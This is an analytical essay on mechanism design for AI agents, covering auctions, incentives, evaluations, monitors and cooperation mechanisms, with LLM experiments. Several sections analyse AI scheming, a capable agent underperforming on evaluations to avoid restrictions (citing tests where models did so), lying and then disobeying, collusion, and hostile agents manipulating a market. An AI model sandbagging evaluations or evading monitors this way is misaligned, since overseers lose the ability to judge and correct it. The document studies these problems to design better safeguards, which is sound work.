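People and models make different mistakes in auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with published experiments on people, who mostly bid too much in second-price auctions. Clock auctions reduced errors for both people and models. Human experiments can therefore help a designer choose between auction formats, but they are a poor guide to the size or direction of a model's errors.

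Explaining the rules can help without changing the interface. Zhu and colleagues also had the models act as students who rank four schools with one place each. Under deferred acceptance, a standard matching procedure, each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. No student can gain from a false ranking, because applying somewhere first and being rejected does not hurt their chances elsewhere. The models still put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. When the instructions added that a rejection only redirects a student to the next choice, the error fell to 0.2%.

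The equivalent advice for auctions, that a bid determines whether you win but not what you pay, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. More reasoning did not always help. A prompt to think about how rivals would bid increased the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. A prompt to consider the worst case increased the share of plans with worst-case language from 2% to 43% but had no clear effect on the bids. Designers should therefore judge an interface by agents' actions rather than their explanations.

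These four models were old by the time the paper appeared. Its panel of stronger models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had an average error of only 3 cents in ordinary sealed auctions, which left almost no error for a clock or an explanation to correct. But telling bidders that the highest rival bid would set their "price to win", an accurate description of the same auction, caused large errors in two of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 went from exact honesty to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from $0.12 to $2.24, while both GPT-5 models remained honest. In 145 plans, most of them written under this wording, Sonnet 5 calculated the best bid for an auction in which winners pay their own bids, which is two-thirds of the value when there are three bidders. Greater capability removed most of the errors, but operators still need to test the exact wording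 on each model they admit.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG fails for language models because their preferences can change with the prompt, leaving no single valuation to report. The theorem assumes a fixed valuation, so this doesn't refute it. But it does show a risk for principals, since an agent could faithfully bid what its prompt leads it to want and still misstate what its principal wants.

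### One owner with several names

In the example of the morning and afternoon hours, suppose C has left and A now values each hour at 7 and both at 14. B still wants only the pair, which it values at 12. If A bids under its own name, it wins both hours and pays 12. If A enters as two agents, one bidding 7 for the morning and the other 7 for the afternoon, the bids match the earlier table, so each name pays 5 and A gets both hours for 10.

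Yokoo and colleagues call this a false-name bid, and it can also make the wrong bidder win. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two radio licences in which one bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair and a rival values each licence at $0.5 billion. The rival should lose, but it enters under two names, each bidding $2 billion for one licence, and both names win. Neither pays anything, because the formula charges each name only for the reported value that the other bidders lose when it takes part, and they get $2 billion with or without it.

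Yokoo and colleagues proved that no payment rule can fix this completely. An auction of several items cannot always choose the best allocation and also make it dominant for everyone to bid honestly under one name. The two hours are enough to see why:

1. In the first table, A would still win if it valued the morning at barely more than 5, and the auction could not then charge it more than that. An A with a value of 7 could make the same report, so it must not pay more than about 5 either. The same goes for C.
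2. An agent that values each hour at 7 must therefore get both for about 10 at most. Otherwise it would split into two names.
3. Now take an agent that values each hour at 5.50 and the pair at 11. B should win with 12, but the agent can claim to value each hour at 7, get both for about 10 and gain about 1. Honesty is not dominant after all.

VCG is safe from false names in some markets, such as when the items are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. The trouble in these examples comes from bidders who want only the complete pair. With such bidders, the operator can sell everything as one bundle, since an extra name cannot lower the price of a single item. Bundling wastes value when different agents should have different hours. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a protocol that resists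 false names and did better than bundling in simulations, though it does not guarantee the best allocation.

Another remedy is to make extra names expensive, which *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) analyses for markets where identities are free to create. A fee above 2 for a second name would remove A's gain in the example with the hours. But the bidder for the radio licences gains $1 billion, so a fee large enough to deter that bidder would also keep out honest newcomers. Tying each agent to a verified owner avoids this problem, but an open network can be far from doing so, judging by Moltbook, the agents' social network that Reid and colleagues describe.

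### Bidders who act together

Separate owners can also cooperate against the seller. In the auction for one hour, A and B could agree that B will stay out. A would then pay C's bid of 4 instead of B's bid of 7, and they could share the 3 they save. An agreement between A and C would not lower the price, because B's bid would still set it at 7. With several items, even bidders who would otherwise lose can profit this way. Two independent firms that each value a radio licence at $0.5 billion could copy the false-name trick by each bidding $2 billion.

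Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, call such agreements probably the most serious practical threat to an auction's revenue. The usual defence is a reserve price, below which the operator won't sell. With a reserve of 6, A and B would save only 1 by colluding, but the hour would go unused whenever nobody valued it at 6 or more. Reserve prices limit the lost revenue but still leave bidders a reason to collude, so operators also need to watch for collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that oversight made language-model sellers less likely to collude. Harris and colleagues leave a collusion-proof version of their auction to future work.

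### Payments that do not balance

VCG can raise far too little money. Suppose one bidder would pay $2 billion for two radio licences together, and two others honestly bid $2 billion for one each. The two small bidders win and pay nothing, for the same reason as before. If one of them had not bid, the seller would have received $2 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom think this weakness rules out VCG for most practical uses.

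When agents trade with each other, the operator may even have to add money. Suppose a seller's agent values an hour at 4 and a buyer's agent values it at 10. Under VCG, the buyer pays 4, which is what the seller gives up, and the seller receives 10, which is what the buyer gains. The operator has to supply the other 6. Vickrey noted this drawback in his original paper. The operator could instead post a fixed price of 7 and let both sides accept or refuse. This requires no subsidy and keeps both sides honest, but it misses worthwhile trades, such as one between a seller who values the hour at 8 and a buyer who values it at 10.

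The opposite problem arises when the agents' owners share the server and don't want the auction to keep their money. In the original auction, A pays 7. If each agent got back a third of this, B could raise its bid from 7 to 9 and increase its rebate from 2.33 to 3. An agent's rebate must therefore not depend on its own bid. One solution is to give each agent a third of the second-highest bid among the others. A and B then get 1.33 each and C gets 2.33, so 5 of the 7 goes back. The remaining 2 has to go to someone outside the auction, because returning it to the agents could again let them gain by bidding dishonestly.

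### Goals that money does not capture

An auction measures value by willingness to pay, so a trading firm's agent may outbid a clinic's agent for an hour that would do more good at the clinic. One remedy is to restrict the allocations the operator may choose, for example by capping any bidder's share. Ausubel and Milgrom note that the proof for VCG still works under such limits. If the operator in the first table forbids anyone to hold both hours, A and C still win, and honest reporting is still a dominant strategy. But B no longer competes with them, so each pays nothing, and the operator loses the 10 it would have collected.

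A designer can also allocate machines without using money. Under deferred acceptance, agents could rank machines as students rank schools, and the operator could give medical jobs priority on some machines. Honest ranking remains a dominant strategy for the agents, but the operator cannot tell from the rankings whether an agent slightly prefers its first choice or cannot work on any other machine.

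Some agents also care about the decision itself as well as their payment. If a software vendor's agent is paid for advice on which software to buy, it may recommend its own product. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes letting advice influence the decision while keeping each adviser's report away from the evaluation that determines its pay. Honest advice survives if

*γ* > *D* + 2*Lε*

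where *γ* is how much more the adviser earns by honesty than by its best lie under a clean evaluation, *D* is what it could gain from swaying the decision, *L* is how much its pay can vary with the verdict, and *ε* is how far its own report can shift the probabilities of the verdicts. Say *γ* is 5, *D* is 3 and *L* is 10. If *ε* is 0.05, the right-hand side is 4 and honesty pays. If *D* rose to 20, the principal could restore honesty by multiplying all payments by ten, since 50 is more than 20 + 10. But if *ε* were 0.3, the right-hand side would include a term of 6 that grows in step with *γ*, and no increase in pay would restore the guarantee.

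## Rewarding agents whose goals and abilities are unknown

An operator who auctions server time knows that every bidder wants hours, dislikes paying and does nothing but bid. The only thing the operator doesn't know is how much each bidder values those hours. An agent built on a language model, however, may have goals that nobody intended and abilities that nobody has noticed, and it keeps acting after it has made its report.

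Rauba and colleagues treat rewarding agents with unknown goals and abilities as what economists call a principal-agent problem. Adverse selection comes from hidden information, as when the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer doesn't. Moral hazard comes from hidden action. In their example, a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a find worth $2,000 from one third to two thirds, and without a find the mine yields $500. On a flat wage the miner has no reason to work hard, so the owner's expected profit is $1,000 even if the wage is zero. With a $100 bonus for a find, hard work earns the miner about $33 more on average. If that is enough to persuade the miner to work hard, the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

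Both problems arise when a supervising agent splits a job among other agents. The supervisor doesn't see everything they have read, can't interpret their internal computations, and may need as long to check every step as to do the work itself. Rauba and colleagues apply the same terms to scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals. Hiding those goals to win trust before deployment is adverse selection, and concealing harmful actions afterwards is moral hazard. But the mine owner's bonus worked because the owner knew that the miner wanted money and what hard work could achieve.

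### An agent's type

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) drop both assumptions in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They describe an agent by its type, which consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the information it will receive about that state before acting. The agent knows its type, but the designer doesn't. When there are several agents, each one's type also includes its beliefs about the others' types, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on.

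The agent first makes a report, which is anything the designer can observe beforehand and base the terms on, such as a test score, an interview or a record of past work. The mechanism returns a recommended plan, and the agent learns something about the world and then acts. Its payoff is the action's value to the agent plus a reward the designer has attached to the action. A reward of minus infinity represents a ban.

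The central assumption is that an agent can hide ability but cannot fake it, because it can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond it. An agent can fake its goals, however, because it can make any report that an equally able agent with different goals can make.

### Lying and then disobeying

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. If the designer can reach a result through some scheme of messages and rewards, it can also reach that result with an incentive-compatible mechanism in which the agent reports its type and receives a recommended plan. The proof builds the agent's own strategy into the mechanism. If a strong agent would have sent a certain message in the original scheme and then acted in a certain way, the new mechanism recommends that action when the agent reports that it is strong. The designer can therefore search only among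 incentive-compatible mechanisms of this kind without missing a better result.

A mechanism also has to rule out lying and disobedience in combination. Suppose a strong agent can delete a database and a weak one can't. The rules ban deletion for agents that report being strong but don't mention it for agents that report being weak. The strong agent gets a payoff of 5 if it reports honestly and obeys, 4 if it claims to be weak and follows the weak agent's instructions, and 9 if it claims to be weak and deletes the database. A designer who checked for lying and disobedience separately would miss this problem. The designer can fix it by banning, after every report, every action the plan doesn't call for, including actions the agent supposedly can't take.

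### Which behaviour rewards can produce

No reward can induce some kinds of behaviour. Suppose a designer wants an agent to repair a server only if it is faulty. The agent can see whether it is faulty, but the designer sees only whether the agent repairs it. If the agent gains 5 from repairing a faulty server and 3 from repairing a healthy one, a fee of 4 per repair works, because the agent then gains 1 from the first repair and loses 1 on the second. If the gains are reversed, no fee works, because it would have to be below 3 for the agent to repair faulty servers and above 5 to deter it from repairing healthy ones.

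The general test for whether a suitable fee exists is to swap the actions between situations and see whether the agent's total gain rises. With the first set of figures, swapping lowers the total from 5 to 3, so a suitable fee exists. With the second set, swapping raises it from 3 to 5, so no fee works. When there are more than two situations, a suitable fee exists only if no cycle of swaps can raise the total, a condition called cyclical monotonicity.

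Bergemann and colleagues call the test "nested" because it applies at two levels. The inner level covers what an agent does after a given report, as with the servers, and the outer level covers the reports themselves. Suppose the designer wants to give agent X wide permissions and agent Y narrow ones, and wide permissions are worth 2 more than narrow ones to X and 6 more to Y. A bonus of 6 for accepting narrow permissions would keep Y honest, but X would also take it, giving up 2 to gain 6. If X cannot pass for Y, there is no cycle to test, and the bonus works. The value of each report at the outer level already allows for the best disobedience that could follow it, so the test catches double deviations.

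A computer can quickly check any one policy by solving a set of linear inequalities, but finding the best policy is harder. How well rewards work also depends on what the designer can observe. If it could see faults as well as repairs, it could set a reward for every combination of the two and get any behaviour the agent is capable of, but rewards would be useless if it could see neither.

### Permissions that depend on an evaluation

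Suppose an agent spends money on repairs, and only the agent knows the right amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount. The agent wants to overspend by a fixed amount, and the designer can only impose a cap. The best cap equals the average right amount in the cases where the cap binds, meaning the agent would otherwise spend more. If the agent wants to overspend by 30, the best cap is 70. It binds whenever the right amount is above 40, and the average of the range from 40 to 100 is 70.

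Bergemann and colleagues allow a continuous range of abilities, but an example with two types is enough to show the result. A weak agent can handle repairs of up to 80, and a strong one can handle repairs of up to 100. The biases in this example are invented.

| | Weak agent's bias | Best cap for it | Strong agent's bias | Best cap for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger is better aligned** | 30 | 70 | 10 | 90 |
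| **Stronger is worse aligned** | 10 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

In the first row, the designer announces a cap of 70 for agents that pass only the easy test and 90 for those that pass the hard one. The strong agent would lose freedom by failing the hard test, and the weak agent cannot pass it. The designer does exactly as well as if it had known both agents' types.

In the second row, the strong agent prefers the weak agent's cap of 80 to its own cap of 60, so it has an incentive to underperform on the evaluation. If the two types are equally common, the designer's average loss is 490 when the strong agent underperforms, compared with 423 if the designer could tell the types apart. To remove this incentive, the strong agent's cap must be at least as high as the weak agent's, which is the opposite of what the designer wants. The designer's best option is a single cap of about 71 for both types, which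 gives an average loss of 468 but means the evaluation has no benefit.

This is a problem for AI companies. Bergemann and colleagues cite the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which set stricter conditions for models that score as more capable. They also cite tests from 2024 in which models deliberately underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

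But asking can work if the designer has something to offer besides permissions. In the example, lowering the cap from 80 to 60 leaves the strong agent worse off by 987, measured by its own preferences. A bonus above 987 for passing the hard test would make it honest, and the weak agent could never collect it. This follows from the outer test above, since the strong agent can imitate the weak one but the weak one can't imitate the strong. The designer then has to find something that the agent values.

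When agents differ only in their goals, any of them can claim any bias. Bergemann and colleagues show that, for moderate biases, a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permissions in this case. That cap equals 100 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If biases of 10 and 30 are equally likely, the cap is about 78. A designer might reduce uncertainty about the bias by studying the agent's internals, or train the agent to have a smaller bias. Each approach makes the other more useful, because a better-aligned agent gets more freedom, and understanding an agent matters more when it has more freedom.

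### Scoring agents on each other's reports

A designer who cannot check an agent's report against the facts can score it against another agent's report, as in the forecasting scheme of Chandra and colleagues. Suppose two agents test a piece of software before release, and half of all such software is sound. If the software is sound, both tests pass. If it is faulty, exactly one test fails, and either test is equally likely to fail. Both agents want the software released regardless, but the designer wants it released only if it is sound.

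An agent whose test passed should put the chance that the other's test also passed at 2/3. An agent whose test failed knows that the other's passed. The designer turns these beliefs into scores:

| | Other agent reports a pass | Other agent reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports a pass** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports a failure** | 1 | −1 |

After a pass, an agent expects a reward of 5/9 for reporting it and 1/3 for reporting a failure. After a failure, it expects 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for reporting a pass. The expected reward for honesty is therefore 2/9 higher in both cases, provided the other agent is honest. The designer also subtracts the value of a release to each agent, so that neither profits from it, and bans any action other than the one determined by the reports.

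With more types, a lie may also bring some private gain, and the designer multiplies the scores until lying no longer benefits the agent. If the gain could be as large as 2, multiplying by 9 would offset it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that scores of this kind can support any behaviour the agents are capable of. The proof requires rewards that cost nothing and have no upper limit. It also relies on two demanding conditions, that each type holds different beliefs about the other agents and that the designer knows those beliefs. An aligned agent and a misaligned one that expect the same reports from everyone else would get the same scores, so the designer cannot use the scores to distinguish them.

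Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium. In the software example, one agent could always report a pass and the other always a failure. Neither would gain by changing its report, and the reports would be uninformative. The agents could also agree to both always report a pass, which earns each of them 7/9 on average instead of the 2/3 they get from honesty, although each could earn more by breaking the agreement. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to later work.

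*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu et al., 2026) tested a related method on language models. Larger models answered questions in 85 domains, and a small model acted as the expert that predicts one answer from another. Scores rose with the size of the answering model, even though none of these models had trained on such scores. According to Bergemann and colleagues, training on the scores also restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive. These results are encouraging for factual answers, but they don't show that scoring reveals an agent's goals.

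### Tying one agent's reward to another's action

Competition can also discipline agents. In the repair budget example, suppose two agents each choose how much to spend on separate jobs that need the same amount. One wants to overspend and the other wants to underspend by the same amount, but the designer doesn't know which is which or how large the bias is. The rewards that Bergemann and colleagues derive then reduce to a fine for disagreement. In this example, the fine is 4.5 times the squared difference between the two amounts chosen.

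If the right amount is 50 and the biases are 10 and −10, the agents would choose 60 and 40 without the fine, and 51 and 49 with it. With the fine, the first agent has a loss of 81 from missing its ideal by 9 and pays a fine of 18, for a total of 99. Moving to 50 or 52 would raise the total to 104.5. The fine reduces the designer's loss from 200 to 2, and a heavier fine would reduce it further.

Both agents must know the right amount, and the designer must know a formula that links their biases. A higher bias in one agent must always mean a lower bias in the other, though the two need not be equal and opposite. If the right amount is 50 and both agents want to overspend by 10, both choose 60 and pay nothing because they agree. Two copies of one model might well share a bias, so this scheme seems least suited to populations of copies, which are the easiest to build.

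A third scheme uses a weak AI monitor, which can detect a strong agent's bias but cannot do the agent's work. Suppose the monitor favours overspending by 10, while the strong agent has a bias of 30 in one case out of 20 and no bias otherwise. If the monitor can only approve or reject the agent, the designer's expected loss is 45. If the monitor sets the agent's rewards, it steers every choice to 10 above the right amount, and the loss is 100. If the strong agent were biased half the time, the losses would be 450 and 100, so the designer should let the monitor set the rewards. Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards that yields the right amount even when the monitor is biased. The menu deters false diagnoses because they would sometimes push the strong agent to an extreme action, but an honest mistake by the monitor would do the same.

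### Whether models have preferences that rewards can reach

The framework applies to any model whose choices are consistent enough to describe as if it were maximising something, whether or not it has desires. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them begin work on the one they chose. The results typically implied that a model would pick its most preferred type of question over its least preferred 97% of the time. More capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring question A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some preferences, such as an aversion to tedious work, had no obvious source in training. These findings fit the framework well, because it assumes that agents have consistent preferences the designer did not choose.

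Other experiments found much less stability. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.2 million choices that five models made while writing news articles, school essays and other texts. The models' broad rankings of outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The size of a reward depends on these rates. If the bonus of 987 lost value by that factor, it would be worth only about 400 to the strong agent, which would then hide its ability.

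In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models chose one option 4.3% of the time when a group vote was described one way and 68.8% of the time when it was described in a logically equivalent way. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, found that the stakes significantly affected choices in 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that as outcomes changed step by step, models' choices usually followed a general trend but kept strictly to the order only 59.5% of the time on average.

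Bergemann and colleagues answer that their results can be read as applying to a model under a particular prompt. The theorems then still hold, but evaluations are less informative, because an agent that passes a test under the evaluator's prompt may have a different type under a customer's prompt.

Even a stable preference may not work as an incentive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured seven models' preferences well enough to predict about 94% of their further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly in 51.2% of decided comparisons, no better than chance. The models could do better, since work written after a direct appeal for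 effort won 76.8% of comparisons. In Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues' *Artificial Effort* (2026), offers of money had no detectable effect on 23 models across eight tasks. That test is weaker evidence, because nobody paid the models and some tasks left almost no room for improvement.

The permission results are therefore better supported than the payment results. A cap of 60 limits an agent whatever it wants, and models have changed their test performance when told that permissions were at stake. Bonuses, peer scores and fines for disagreement work only if the agent cares about what it gains or loses, and agents don't appear to care about promises in a prompt.

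### Training and commitment

Developers could instead reward agents during training, but training changes the preferences that the theory holds fixed. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists this as an open problem, because in most economic models nobody can rewrite an agent's utility function in response to its behaviour. Rauba and colleagues defend the assumption that agents are rational on the grounds that developers train models to optimise an objective, but a model may not pursue that objective after training. For example, an agent fined during training for disagreeing with its partner might learn to aim for the right amount, or it might learn to copy its partner. One objection to *Alignment as equilibrium design* (2026), which also takes an economic view of alignment, is that whether an agent behaves well where nobody can check depends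 on how its training generalises.

The framework also assumes that the designer can list every action any agent might take, even if the designer doesn't know which ones a given agent can take. The UK AI Security Institute points to a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that doesn't require such a list. When a principal doesn't know what an agent can do, paying the agent a fixed share of the output gives the best guarantee. But Carroll's proof excludes actions that could severely harm the principal, which are the main worry with AI agents.

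Finally, the designer has to keep its word. Once a strong, badly aligned agent has passed the hard test, the designer has the information it wanted and would do better to withhold the bonus. An agent that expects this will fail the test, just as Kydland and Prescott's homeowners build on the flood plain because they expect levees. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that, without commitment, testing helps only if the agent has imperfect recall and so cannot always tell a test from the real task. *What transactive energy already knows* (2026), in the newsletter Knowledge Problem, makes the opposite objection, that the designer's beliefs are fixed and nobody in the model has the standing to revise the rules. A designer could meet both concerns by publishing the revision procedure in advance and exempting rewards already earned.

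### Data that could test the theory

Bergemann and colleagues report no experiments, but their predictions are specific enough to test. Researchers could train agents to have known biases and abilities, then offer them the two sets of caps in the table. If the theory is right, the agents will report honestly under the first set and hide their ability under the second, and a large enough bonus will make them honest again. If the size of the bonus made no difference, the part of the theory about payments would not apply to those agents.

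Peer scoring is easier to check. Researchers could ask agents with different goals to predict one another's reports. If the predictions were the same, scaling the scores by any amount would not separate the agents. For populations with many principals, *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) provides separate measures of alignment and capability that researchers can estimate from limited observations. They could use those estimates to find out whether more capable agents tend to be better or worse aligned, and so whether testing ability can help the designer set permissions.

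## Making cooperation pay with reputation, mediators and contracts

A fine for defecting solves the prisoner's dilemma, but somebody outside the game has to impose it. Agents can sometimes cooperate without such an authority if they will meet again, if others will hear how they behaved, or if they can bind themselves in advance. The payoffs from the opening example are enough to work out what each arrangement needs. The agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.

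### Playing again

Suppose that after every round there is a probability *δ* that the same two agents play another. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. If both keep cooperating, each expects

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2 / (1 − *δ*)

An agent that defects now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *δ* is one half or more. When *δ* is 0.8, which means five rounds on average, cooperation yields a total of 10 and defection 7.

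The threat is credible because an agent facing a permanent defector does best by defecting too. But it is harsh, since one mistaken move ends cooperation for good. Shorter retaliation can be enough to deter defection. A defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in each round of retaliation, so with *δ* at 0.8 it loses only 0.8 from one round, which is less than it gained, but 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 from two.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they do, both will defect in that round, so neither loses anything later by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

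### Reputation

When partners keep changing, other agents have to retaliate for the victim. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which one agent can give up *c* so that another gains *b*, and the roles alternate. They prove that cooperation can last if agents value the next round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the present one. An agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma loses 1 and its partner gains 2, so the threshold is again one half. Other agents must also learn what happened, or everybody will defect. Public messages from the recipients are enough if the recipients tell the truth and others act on what they hear.

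A simple record of past moves can lead agents to punish the wrong one. Suppose B defects against C, and A then defects against B in retaliation. If D sees only that A defected, D will retaliate against A, who would have done better not to punish B. In theory, therefore, the record should also show whom each agent was facing.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party with published rules to which agents may hand over a decision. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

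| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is at least as good as the alternatives in every column, so it is a dominant strategy. Two agents that delegate get 2 each. The rule for lone delegators is essential because, if the mediator cooperated on behalf of every agent that delegated, an agent could get 3 by defecting against a delegating partner.

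### Contracts

Suppose instead that A and B sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount *x*. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 3 − *x* and cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields *x* and defecting yields 1. If *x* is more than 1, cooperating is better in both cases, so both agents cooperate and neither has to pay. Each agent gains by signing, because it gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

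Somebody has to see who defected and collect the payment. If that works only half the time, *x* must be more than 2.

### Six models in four dilemmas

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that repetition, a sufficiently detailed reputation system, mediators and contracts can all sustain cooperation in any dilemma of this type. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under each of them, so the theory does not show which will work best in practice.

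The experiments used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. None of these is a leading model now. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game of contributing to a shared fund, a pricing game in which each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, and a game in which an investor must trust a business to share its returns. In repeated games, *δ* was 0.8 and players saw the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, every player proposed a design, the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning design.

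The table gives average payoffs, with 0% for universal defection and 100% for full cooperation. "After selection" refers to a simulated population in which models that earn more gain a larger share over 1,000 steps, as if users kept switching to the more successful ones.

| | All four dilemmas | After selection | Prisoner's dilemma alone (1 to 2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 7% | 2% | 1.10 |
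| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% | 1.77 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | not measured | 1.41 |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 23% | not measured | 1.36 |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% | 1.83 |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% | 1.84 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection drove it out. With a mechanism, selection favoured cooperation because it removed erratic players. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

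Mediators and contracts did equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, so contracts' lead comes from the other games. The three-player fund suggests why. If each player delegates to the mediator 80% of the time, all three do so only 51% of the time, and a single player who doesn't delegate can prevent the mediator from cooperating for anyone. A good contract, by contrast, makes cooperating better for each player than defecting, whatever the others do.

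### A market with hostile agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tried a wider range of mechanisms in a setting closer to real trade. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each made one of three goods. An agent lost 1 for every unit it made and gained 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two goods, so making two units and swapping them for one of each gained it 4 overall. An agent could also defect by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. Each agent could deal with only seven to nine neighbours and remembered how they had behaved.

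The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. Ng and Shen added 4 hostile agents after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. These agents defected every time. The table shows the average honest agent's gain.

| | Added to ordinary conversation | Rounds 1–50, no hostile agents | Rounds 151–200, 16 hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | a neutral party that carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
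| **Network rewiring** | public scores, and freedom to change neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| **Governance** | a regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| **Baseline** | nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| **Contracting** | signed contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| **Global reputation** | public scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| **Judicial** | paid complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
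| **Costly sanctions** | paying 1 to make another agent lose 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation ranked first, at 29% above the baseline. If both sides of a trade delegated to the mediator, it exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. Mediation was free and took one step, and agents used it for 58% of trades. However, gains were less equal than under the regulator.

Costly sanctions came last, probably because honest agents were punishing one another. The market was already 41% below the baseline in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile agent arrived, and each sanction of this size destroys 4 units of value in all. Ng and Shen blame free-riding, since each agent would rather let others bear the expense of punishment. But if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as the baseline.

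Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with hostile agents that ran on the same language model, and rewrote their instructions six times. The strongest version reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. These attackers sent private messages that cited a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also sent honest agents large numbers of tempting proposals. In the 50 rounds after the first attackers arrived, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%. Mediation could guarantee only trades that both sides had agreed to, and agents still had to trust each other enough to agree.

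Ng and Shen ran each condition and each attack only once. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' gains by 14%, which they attribute to the extra trade it brought. If chance can produce differences of that size, it could also explain the 13.3% loss.

### Why contracts did well in one study and poorly in the other

Contracts could improve outcomes much more in *CoopEval* than in the market. The models in *CoopEval* almost always defected without a mechanism, so a contract could add nearly the whole value of cooperation. The agents in the market expected to meet the same neighbours many times and could stop dealing with cheats, which already supported cooperation. Honest agents there gained little from a promise they would have kept anyway.

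Contracts were also harder to use in the market than in *CoopEval*, where players voted once, accepted once and made their move. Each market contract needed a proposal, a signature and a delivery. Agents proposed 4,817 contracts, of which their partners rejected 723 and let 725 expire. The agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the baseline and 8,330 under mediation.

Finally, the market's contracts did not reliably deter cheating. Of the 3,330 that came due, agents breached 708, or 21%. Hostile agents, which ignored costs, presumably account for some of these. The penalty may also have been too small for large trades. It was always 6, but an agent could gain 9 by promising three units and then swapping them elsewhere for three it needed. The penalty has to exceed the gain from defecting, just as *x* has to exceed 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

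Contracts performed better than their rank suggests. With contracts, honest agents gained 79 less than in the baseline over the whole run, but 47 of that shortfall came in the first 50 rounds, when there were no hostile agents. In the last 50 rounds, with 16 hostile agents present, honest agents gained slightly more than in the baseline. The fall in the number of trades also overstates the loss, because 22% of the baseline's trades produced 93% of its gains.

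Agents also find some contracts hard to write. In *CoopEval*'s investment game, where the two players have different roles, most models' proposals made cooperation an equilibrium only 50 to 67% of the time. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiated their own terms and likewise performed poorly when their positions were unequal. A designer could supply standard contracts for such cases.

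### Reputation when agents can choose their partners

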